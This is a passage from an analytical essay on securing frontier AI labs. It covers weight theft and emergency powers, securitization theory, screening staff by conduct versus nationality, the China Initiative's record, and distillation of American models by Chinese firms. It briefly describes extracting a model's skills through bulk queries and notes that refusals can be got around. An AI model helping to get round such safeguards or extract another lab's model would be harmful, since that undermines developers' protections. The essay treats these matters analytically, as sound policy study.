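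A theft also would not necessarily end the contest. The thief would still need enough chips to use the model at scale, and the Harrises themselves suggest that the United States could stay ahead by running the same model on more chips. The first premise holds in its strongest form only if the stolen model greatly speeds up research, the thief has the chips to exploit it, and a lead of months is decisive. All three could be true, but the third is the most speculative because nobody has yet seen how much advantage a lead in superintelligence would give.

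Terrorists are a different case because they could do great harm without overtaking anybody. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people. A reader of Hendrycks's post replied that the attack showed how impractical nerve gas is, since the group spent a great deal of time on it and killed about as many people as a lone gunman might. They disagree over whether a lack of skill held such groups back. If it did, a stolen model that supplied the skill would be very dangerous in their hands, and the case for protecting weights would not depend on China.

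### Who pays for security

The second premise is much better supported. Aschenbrenner calls lab security a "tragedy of the commons", a situation in which each party gains by neglecting something they all need. Suppose security controls would slow research by 10 per cent at two equally good labs. If only one lab adopts them, it falls about five weeks behind the other in a year. If both do, neither falls behind and both are harder to steal from.

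IFP likewise calls the lack of investment in security a "clear market failure", because a lab that spent enough to stop China's best hackers might lose ground to its competitors. A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a harsher explanation. He guessed that the company's leaders knew China had probably breached the company's security and did not care, because they expected "a slap on the wrist" at most from the government but expected to lose their power if the company fell behind. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

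But market failure is a standard argument for regulation. Factories pollute rivers because the harm falls on people downstream, and legislatures respond with limits and fines that apply to every factory. If labs neglect security because each fears falling behind competitors, a rule that binds all of them removes that fear. If they neglect it because penalties are too small, a legislature can raise them. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and an ordinary amendment could raise it.

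Some companies also protect secrets well without any government programme. Aschenbrenner's example is quantitative trading firms, whose staff could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. He thinks labs could probably resist routine economic espionage by copying such firms, and would need government help only once a state makes stealing AI its first priority.

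### What haste can buy

An emergency order can skip hearings, permits and procurement rules, but engineers still have to design and test the hardware. Harris and Harris report that several teams have studied whether existing data centres can be brought up to the necessary standard, and have tentatively concluded that they can't. New ones take years to build. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, hopes to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years, according to a talk by one of its leaders on data centre and model weight security.

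Suppose a law takes 18 months to pass, an emergency order takes one month, and labs then need three years to comply with either. Labs would be ready after 54 months under the law and 37 months under the order. The order makes a difference only if the dangerous model arrives between those two dates. If it arrives sooner, neither route is fast enough, and if it arrives later, both are. The gap between the dates narrows if labs start work before the law passes and widens if legislators do nothing.

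*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a lab's level of security matters even if it cannot stop the best state hackers. It also warns that state-proof security would greatly slow research on AI safety. This complicates Aschenbrenner's argument, since he wants a protected lead partly so that researchers have time to make AI safe.

He wrote in June 2024 that American labs would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The public cannot know whether they did. During those two years, Europe's first security requirements for frontier models took effect and California passed its own law. These rules are far weaker than what he asked for, but legislatures evidently can act within that period.

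### What the government would add

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that labs need help from the state, and much of that help requires no emergency. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers an extreme scenario in which the government centralizes AI development. The Harrises' own first recommendation is much milder. They say the government should regularly brief labs on threats and declassify useful warnings faster.

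Aschenbrenner reports an anonymous security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights even if labs did everything they could on their own, and that only something like a government project would bring the probability below 10 per cent. He does not explain how the expert arrived at the figure. His own list of what foreign spies have achieved gives some reason to doubt that a government project would be that secure, because it includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an isolated nuclear weapons programme.

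Most of the energy, defence and security specialists the Harrises consulted, including some inside the government, did not think the government would manage a national project well from day to day. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and the Harrises expect a secure project to cost significantly more per year. They therefore want private investors to keep paying for most of it. They also acknowledge that a project secret enough to be safe from spies would leave an enormously powerful technology in the hands of a few people.

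### Whose survival?

Gideon Futerman, posting as Deogin, published a reply to Aschenbrenner within weeks. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) applies securitization theory to *Situational Awareness*, treating the essays as a securitizing move. According to Futerman, Aschenbrenner presents the race with China as a fact readers must face, but the essays help create that race by persuading powerful people that they are in one.

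Futerman relies on Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis on macrosecuritization, which means securitizing an issue on behalf of something larger than a state, in this case humanity. Sears examined ten attempts, including those on the international control of atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, climate change and AI, to learn why great powers so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. In the failures he found two competing narratives. In one, the technology threatened humanity and mutual restraint was needed, but the narrative that prevailed was that a rival threatened the nation and superiority was needed. After 1945, for example, the great powers gave up on international control of atomic energy and built more bombs.

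Aschenbrenner's essays frame AI mainly as a matter of national security. By Futerman's count, they mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to an existential race with China and only one clearly refers to a risk that AI poses to humanity. Futerman thinks that securitizing AI on behalf of humanity would probably be safer in the long run than ordinary politics, if it worked, so he does not object to securitization as such.

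Sears's ten cases cannot show whether talk of national security causes cooperation to fail. Great powers that distrust each other are likely both to talk about national security and to refuse to cooperate, so the talk may be a symptom of their rivalry more than a cause of the failure. The pattern also has exceptions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated a treaty to ban them.

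They also apply this to model weights. If the US government made labs protect their weights to stop China from copying them, the same controls would keep the models away from terrorists and slow the spread of dangerous AI, which benefits everyone. That seems right, and it means Futerman's criticism applies much less to the controls than to the remedies, because an encrypted server does not provoke a rival the way an offensive programme to delay its research almost certainly would.

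Aschenbrenner's defenders can answer that cooperation is not an option. No national security professional whom the Harrises spoke to took the idea of cooperating with China or Russia seriously, and they cite Russia's violations of a missile treaty as a reason for distrust. They would consider agreements that each side could verify technically, but they think the tools are years away. Since they wrote, 1,300 lab employees have signed the July 2026 letter asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, and IFP has recommended using the existing dialogue between the United States and China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Neither is an agreement, but lab employees are now asking for something that the Harrises' sources dismissed.

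### Two studies of official language

Futerman analysed one writer, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the same patterns in 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, CNN, and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often the codes appeared together.

Regulation appeared together with risk 66 times but with threat only seven times and with adversary once. Militarization appeared with adversary 18 times. The authors conclude that American officials talk about AI in two distinct ways. One names an opponent and calls for urgent action, while the other describes dangers that agencies can manage. Which one a text uses seems to depend on the institution that produced it:

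| Share of all coded passages | President Biden's 2023 executive order | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| Militarization | 1.6% | 10.7% |

The authors also counted 696 mentions of China in the commission's report. Technical organizations mostly spoke of dangers to humanity, but the authors single out Aschenbrenner as an exception.

Twenty-five texts are a small sample, and the two researchers chose them. A commission on national security could also be expected to write about national security. The study is useful for showing that both ways of talking exist within one government, but it does not measure whether either persuaded anybody. The researchers' preference for managing risks over fighting threats is reasonable, but it comes from their theory rather than the counts. They also thank Futerman for his comments, so their work is not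 a wholly independent check on his.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. Their software moved a window 15 words wide through each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. It then scored each pair by how much more often they met than chance would predict:

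NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. "Safety" was most strongly associated with "health" in the European texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words but regulate different things, with Europe certifying products, the United States tuning systems and China protecting social order.

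The American result is weaker than it looks. "Safety" appeared in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and the two together in 14. The published score implies about 2,000 windows, so the words would appear together by chance in only about two. But if the window moves one word at a time, a single use of a word falls into 15 windows, so the finding may rest on one sentence where the two words are side by side. The Chinese figure for "stability", 135 windows, would correspond to about nine uses. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do, and that their data cover a short period.

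Neither study deals specifically with lab security, and both end before the events of 2026. They suggest that the language of survival did not dominate official American writing on AI in the periods they cover. Much of that writing was about managing risks.

### How far the audience has accepted the argument

The argument's main audience is officials and lab executives, and some officials accepted it early. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work.

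The government has not adopted that recommendation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, calls what has happened instead "soft nationalization", in which labs stay in private hands while the government gains increasing influence over them. In the first stage the government learns what labs are building, in the second it sets conditions on access and release, and in the third it brings them into secret work. It would probably seize labs outright only after a crisis, partly because seizure would raise constitutional and financial questions. The United States was then somewhere between the first two stages. An executive order of June 2026 rejected compulsory licences and gave labs a voluntary 30-day procedure for showing new models to the government. But officials also restricted access to an Anthropic model that month, and a draft Senate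 bill mentioned "potential nationalization".

The essay lists four events that could push Washington further: a model with alarming new abilities, a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. It does not list the theft of an American model. Officials have so far tried to control who may use the models and for what, but have largely left the labs to protect the weights. They treat AI as a security matter but have not accepted the specific argument about theft.

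In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge brings the issue closer to the people Aschenbrenner hoped to reach. But creating a task force does not suspend any rules, so the announcement is more evidence of attention than of completed securitization.

Chinese officials use similar language. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that endangered China's critical infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. He also warned that AI threatened the country's political system and ideology.

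American rhetoric is at most part of the explanation. Chen could also point to the models' abilities, and the head of a secret police service has his own reasons to see threats everywhere. Still, each side can now quote the other to support its case. The Cairo Review warns that the more American labs justify their security by the need to stay ahead of China, the more reason Beijing has to regard them as part of a national security project. The day after Chen's article appeared, though, China's internet regulator published new AI guidelines that treated "loss of control" as a core risk, a danger that both governments face and can describe without invoking an enemy.

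### Would an emergency be justified?

The Copenhagen School mostly warns against securitization. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd adapts the conditions of just war theory to set out when it would be morally permissible. The existential threat must be real, not merely claimed, and the thing under threat must deserve protection because it meets basic human needs. Those who securitize must sincerely intend to protect it and must expect to do more good than harm. Securitization must also be more likely to succeed than the alternatives. The measures must fit the threat, respect certain human rights, and end once the threat has passed.

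Humanity clearly deserves protection in Floyd's sense, and so do democratic states that look after their people. An American lead in AI deserves it only as a means to an end. This matters because Harris and Harris want to secure a "lasting advantage" over China, which goes beyond preventing a theft. It is harder to assess whether the people making the argument are sincere. Aschenbrenner founded an AI investment firm and may profit if people share his expectations, but he may also have founded it because he believes them.

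The threat is plausible, but nobody has established it to the standard that Floyd's first condition seems to require. On the condition that weighs good against harm, the result depends on the remedy. Making labs reduce the number of people who can copy the weights does well, because the harm is some inconvenience. A national project that sabotages its rivals does badly, because it could start a conflict between nuclear powers. The Harrises acknowledge this risk, although they think that the present course carries a similar one.

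That leaves the comparison with alternatives, which serves much the same purpose as the last-resort condition in just war theory. The main alternative is ordinary law, and governments have hardly tried it. No law yet requires a frontier lab to reach SL4, so it is hard to argue that ordinary law is inadequate.

Defenders of emergency measures can reply that last resort has never meant trying everything else first. A country under attack need not wait for every negotiation to fail if it has good reason to expect failure. If superintelligence is two years away, a government that spends those years testing a weaker policy may never get to try a stronger one. Recent progress in AI has made this serious reply stronger than it was in 2024.

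The argument for emergency measures requires evidence that they would work in the time available, and Aschenbrenner and the Harrises provide little. They say that the most secure facilities take years to build, so a government in a hurry would mostly adopt measures that are quick to impose, such as searching phones, dismissing staff and excluding the public from decisions. These measures restrict people's rights the most, and they do nothing to stop a hacker who exploits a software flaw.

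Floyd's conditions are easier to meet for smaller measures. If an intelligence agency discovered that foreign hackers were copying a dangerous model, the government might order the lab to disconnect a data centre for a week without a hearing, and explain the order to a judge afterwards. The threat would be specific, no slower measure would help, and the order would expire before it could become routine.

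## Screening staff and the question of nationality

Labs have good reasons to screen their staff even when there is no emergency. But screening, unlike encryption, requires a lab to judge individual people and decide whether their country of origin should count against them.

### From the job application to the last day

Employers run insider-risk programmes to stop their own staff from stealing secrets or helping others steal them. A programme usually starts with a background check. The lab, or an agency it pays, confirms applicants' identities, contacts their former employers and universities, and checks whether they have criminal convictions or appear on sanctions lists. The check covers only the past, so it can't catch a recruit who is honest when hired but later takes a bribe or gives in to threats.

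After hiring, the lab limits what each person can access. Under the principle of least privilege, employees get only the permissions their current task requires and lose them when the task ends. The lab also separates projects into compartments. People on one project cannot open another project's documents or enter its rooms, so a spy who recruits one of them learns only about that project.

The lab also uses monitoring software to detect unusual behaviour. The software compares what people do with their own habits and those of colleagues in similar jobs, and alerts the security team if someone downloads thousands of files overnight. It can also compare different records to detect when a badge is scanned in California while its owner is abroad. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google while Ding was in China.

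Even accurate software for detecting theft mostly flags innocent people, because few employees steal. Suppose five of a lab's 5,000 employees are stealing from it, and its software catches four of them but also flags 1 per cent of the honest employees, or about 50 people. An alert alone is therefore enough reason to check someone's logs but not to suspend them.

Offboarding is the last step. The lab closes a departing employee's accounts, collects devices, and reviews recent downloads, since people who take files to a new job often copy them in their final weeks.

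Some screening programmes do not cover the people with the widest access. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security had recruited. China denied any espionage, Huang said he did not believe she was a spy, and Nvidia's board did not think the company had lost any secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, concluded that colleagues need a way to intervene when the boss won't listen.

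### Turnstiles, tents and former spies

The *Financial Times* described the labs' own programmes on 24 November 2026, citing a person familiar with each company's plans (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". A "tent" seems to be a compartment, since the newspaper had reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on one unreleased model had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared areas. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025.

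Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its own staff.

Counterintelligence hiring has also risen, according to Revelio Labs workforce data that Reuters compiled and Ma cites. By mid-November, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The labs were growing quickly anyway, so the counts don't show how much more of their effort went into watching staff.

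Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also advised staff on how to behave outside work, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation. The advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. None of the measures in these two accounts distinguishes staff by nationality, though this last one would distinguish them by sex and marital status.

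In its stock market filing, Anthropic said it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. North Korea has placed thousands of remote workers in Western companies this way, according to US prosecutors, often under the stolen identities of real Americans. In July 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 admitted it had hired one. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which found no problems because it was run on the American whose identity he was using. KnowBe4's security team noticed when his new laptop began loading malware, and cut it off about 25 minutes later. A rule against hiring foreigners would not have stopped him, because he had applied as an American.

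### Screening by conduct or by origin

A lab that screens by conduct and access considers what a job would let someone steal and what that person has done. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a version with more scrutiny for greater access. Most employees would need only immigration-status and sanctions-list checks. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous biological or hacking knowledge would be asked about foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a government clearance, with continuous checks afterwards.

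Screening by origin starts from a person's birthplace or citizenship. In October 2026, advocacy groups called foreign nationals at OpenAI, Google and other AI companies a national security threat (Casiano, 2026, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*). Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens (*Washington Post* extracts in Slashdot, 2026, *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies*).

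They were responding to the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that on about 30 September OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It also alleges that OpenAI worked out that someone had installed the recorder two days earlier, and that security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

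CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought his wife's plane ticket home. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, and his lawyer says they acknowledged having no new evidence that he did. The director of national intelligence nonetheless cited the arrest as a reason winning the race to superintelligence was "a national security prerogative".

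Even if every allegation is true, the case only weakly supports screening by origin. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) point out in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that Alfozan looked ideal on paper. He had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than ten years. He also held a green card, and US export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens. Screening by origin would have flagged him only if it covered green-card holders and listed Saudi Arabia, an American partner. Screening by conduct was also imperfect. Investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer and are still trying to establish what he meant to do with them.

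In a broader count, Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil for governments or companies between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. Immigrants were heavily over-represented, since they made up only about an eighth of the population, although investigators may also have looked harder at them. But nearly two in five of the spies were native-born, like Robert Hanssen, who sold FBI secrets to Moscow for two decades.

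Suppose, in line with these proportions, that 2,000 of the lab's 5,000 staff were born abroad and that three of its five thieves are among them. Dismissing all 2,000 would remove three thieves and 1,997 honest people, and two thieves would remain. If the lab instead let only 50 people copy the weights, chosen without regard to origin or honesty, the average number of thieves able to copy them would fall from five to 0.05. A determined spy would try to become one of the 50, so those jobs deserve the closest vetting.

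The best argument for considering origin is that a government can threaten an employee's parents if they live in its territory. Monitoring software can't detect that threat until the employee gives in to it. But the employee can report it, and people report more readily when they don't expect to become suspects. An engineer in Google's AI division told *The New York Times* that a woman approached him in a New York gym and claimed to come from near the small California town where he grew up. It "felt off", so he told Google's security team, who later said she was most likely a spy. Screening by nationality would have given the team no reason to investigate him.

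Conduct and origin are also hard to separate. Just Security takes its questions about foreign contacts from American arms export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar a person from access but "substantive contacts" with certain countries may. These contacts include regular travel there and continuing contact with their nationals. An engineer from Shanghai who visits her mother there every year meets both conditions. A hurried reviewer who skipped the further questions a fair review requires would reject most people from China, even without a written rule about nationality.

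### What a lab would lose

A lab that excluded foreign-born researchers would lose a large share of the people it could hire. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Just Security. Just Security also cites a count in which 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Many people in both groups are now American citizens, so these figures overstate the share of researchers that a rule based on citizenship would exclude and are closer to the share that a rule based on origin would exclude.

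In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them. China is also recruiting these researchers. Its government has created a visa for scientists and offers them large grants, while the Trump administration has made foreign researchers harder to hire, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The United States has so far kept a very large lead. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working there in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite move. Employers who drove such researchers out would give a rival country what those researchers know, and export rules could not recover it.

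Screening by origin would also require changes to US law. Employers may not discriminate by national origin, and in most cases may not prefer citizens to permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab that adopted Luckey and Maguire's suggestion as a hiring rule would risk lawsuits until the government created an exception.

### The China Initiative

The US government has already tried a research security programme that named China as the enemy. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. He wanted prosecutors to prioritise trade-secret theft and hacking, examine Chinese investment and supply chains, and deal with "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in universities, laboratories and defence companies whom China might use to obtain technology. Relations were already tense. The FBI's director and senior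 White House figures portrayed Chinese people studying in the United States as potential threats, and some Chinese scholars said officials had revoked their ten-year visas without explanation, according to the South China Morning Post.

The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case, so outsiders had to work out which cases counted. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021), an investigation for *MIT Technology Review*, found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against stealing trade secrets. By late 2021 prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. This conviction rate makes the programme look weaker than it was, because many of the other defendants were hackers or officials in China whom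 American courts are unlikely to try.

Over time the programme turned from theft to paperwork. About half of the cases that prosecutors announced in 2020 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that an academic had allegedly failed to tell a university or funding agency about a post or grant in China. These cases went badly:

- FBI agents followed Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years. At his trial an agent admitted having used false information to suggest that Hu worked for China's military. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021.
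- Prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 with hiding Chinese ties from the Department of Energy. They dropped the case a year later, after department officials said that it had not required him to disclose them.
- A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024.
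- In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting Chinese researchers whom they had accused of concealing military links.

The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted of lying about his income and position at a university in Wuhan. He served six months of house arrest.

Researchers then measured the effect on scientists who had never faced charges. Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at American research universities in 2021 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. About half of those of Chinese descent feared surveillance by the US government, compared with 12 per cent of the others. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese American researchers, of whom 72 per cent did not feel safe as academics and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the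 country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer both surveys, and hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic must account for some of the fear.

On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative after a three-month review. He said genuine security concerns had motivated the prosecutors, but he thought grouping cases under China's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. The department would continue to prosecute people who spied for any country, and his division would supervise cases against academics more closely.

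### What its defenders say

The initiative's defenders cite the Justice Department's estimate that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage cases involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney who charged Lieber and Chen, argued in 2020 that if France were stealing American technology, prosecutors would look for French people. Defenders can also point to the jury convictions of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain jet engine secrets from GE Aviation, and You Xiaorong, a chemist who took formulas for drink-can coatings from Coca-Cola. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to revive the initiative, but it never became law.

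Prosecutors' shift away from theft weakens Lelling's argument. By late 2021 he himself thought that the initiative had drifted and that the department should close parts of it. The initiative's name may have contributed to the drift, since an office told to find cases about China can count a case over an undisclosed Chinese grant as a success. Prosecutors also didn't need the name. In 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which had charged 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, according to IANS. The Trump administration later disbanded the strike force.

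The initiative's record is an imperfect guide for AI companies. Unlike universities, which publish most of what they learn, these companies have real secrets, and the initiative's best cases came from companies. A manager who refuses someone access to model weights also does far less harm than a prosecutor who puts an innocent person on trial. No one can tell how many thefts the initiative deterred. Its record is better evidence of how investigators behave once they are looking for ties to a particular country, and of how many honest people conclude that they are under suspicion.

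Judged by this reference's five signs of securitization, the initiative named an enemy, but the usual rules still applied in court. Hu was tried before a judge and jury and was acquitted. The Justice Department made a securitizing move that the courts largely declined to accept.

### Vetting without a speech

Scientists whose cases never went to court had fewer protections. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote confidentially to universities about grant holders it suspected of hiding foreign ties. In 2023 Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science* that the agency had named 246 scientists, 81 per cent of whom identified as Asian, and that 103 of them had lost their jobs. Few were criminally charged. Some had broken disclosure rules, but universities that depended on NIH money had little reason to defend the scientists, and the public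 heard almost nothing about the cases.

The Paris School would treat this as securitization by routine, but the Copenhagen School can explain much of it too. A confidential letter is still a speech act, and its audience was the university administrators who accepted it. A lab's head of security could also persuade three executives in a closed meeting that engineers from one country are a danger to the nation. If managers then denied those engineers the hearings their colleagues get, the lab would have securitized part of its staff without any public statement. The Copenhagen School has more difficulty explaining software that sorts people without any speech. The Pentagon plans to use AI to check the professors it funds for ties to China, and experts quoted in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) warn that errors in the software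 could cause it to miss real espionage unless people make the final judgement.

Labs can also face outside pressure without a formal rule. After Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI employees discussed on internal chat whether the Trump administration would press the company not to hire foreigners, according to Slashdot. The Pentagon's chief technology officer had already told a court in March 2026 that the department's concerns included Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China. In June, a federal order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing two models. A cautious manager might respond by quietly hiring fewer Chinese engineers, and there would be no formal rule for anyone to appeal.

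California requires employers who commission certain background reports to tell applicants about them, get their written consent and let them ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this prevents companies from checking for foreign influence, because an applicant should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that federal agencies keep the sensitive information and send labs only a recommendation, and that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few sensitive jobs. The case for secrecy is sound, since a spy could learn a lot from such a report, but an honest applicant could lose a job over a mistaken identity and never learn of the mistake.

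Government clearances show that secrecy need not go that far. Since 1995, federal employees and contractors who fail a clearance review have had the right to receive a written explanation as detailed as national security permits, to reply, and to appeal to a panel. Congress could attach the same rights to any federal recommendation about a lab's staff.

A lab could also check its programme for hidden sorting by comparing how often investigations of employees from different countries find real breaches of policy. Suppose that over several years it investigates 40 employees born in one country and 40 others, and finds breaches in two cases in the first group and ten in the second. The lab would then probably be investigating people from that country on weaker evidence. An outside auditor could publish those four numbers without naming anyone.

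## How copying a model's answers became a national-security matter

A rival can learn from a lab's models from outside the lab by opening an account, asking a model many questions, and training its own model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, and they used to treat it as a breach of contract when outsiders did it without permission. In September 2026 three American security agencies called such copying "malicious" and named six Chinese companies.

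### How distillation works

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. They write prompts that exercise a skill they want, such as repairing faulty code, and send them in bulk to the teacher. After discarding the poor answers, they train the student to predict each answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

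L = −Σ ln p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

where x is the prompt, y<sub>t</sub> is the teacher's next token, and p is the probability the student gave it. A token that the student thought 10 per cent likely adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it thought 90 per cent likely adds only 0.1. The student therefore learns to answer similar questions much as the teacher would. A lab that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose, but outside customers usually see only the text.

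Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, can require little text. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

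Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including ones nobody thought to ask about, while a distiller gets only selected skills and still needs a capable student model and the chips to train it. Distillers can't copy a model the lab keeps internal, and they have to collect new answers for each release. The lab can close their accounts but can't take back the answers they already have. Limiting the data that leaves the lab's servers doesn't help much, because the lab's business depends on sending answers to customers.

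Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also argues that a student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because learning to write good code does not teach a model to refuse requests for a bioweapon. But a distiller can collect only the answers the teacher gives, so the teacher's refusals also keep its most dangerous knowledge out of the student's training data, unless someone gets around them.

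### A breach of contract

Distillation is not itself illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. If a customer breaks these terms, the lab can close the account or sue for breach of contract.

Other laws fit less well. American copyright protects human authorship, so it is hard for a lab to claim its model's answers. Trade secret law is hard to apply to answers that labs sell to anyone who pays, but a lab has a stronger case against a customer who lies to gain access or extracts reasoning the lab has hidden. Opening accounts with false identities may also be fraud, whatever the accounts are for. According to AsiaOne's sources, when US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, they warned only that some of the activity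 could amount to intellectual-property theft.

American labs are in an awkward position to call this copying theft. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that authors, artists and media organizations are suing the labs, accusing them of illegally training on protected work.

### From breach to "attack"

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately distilled" its models. "Inappropriately" is a mild word that a company might also use for minor misconduct.

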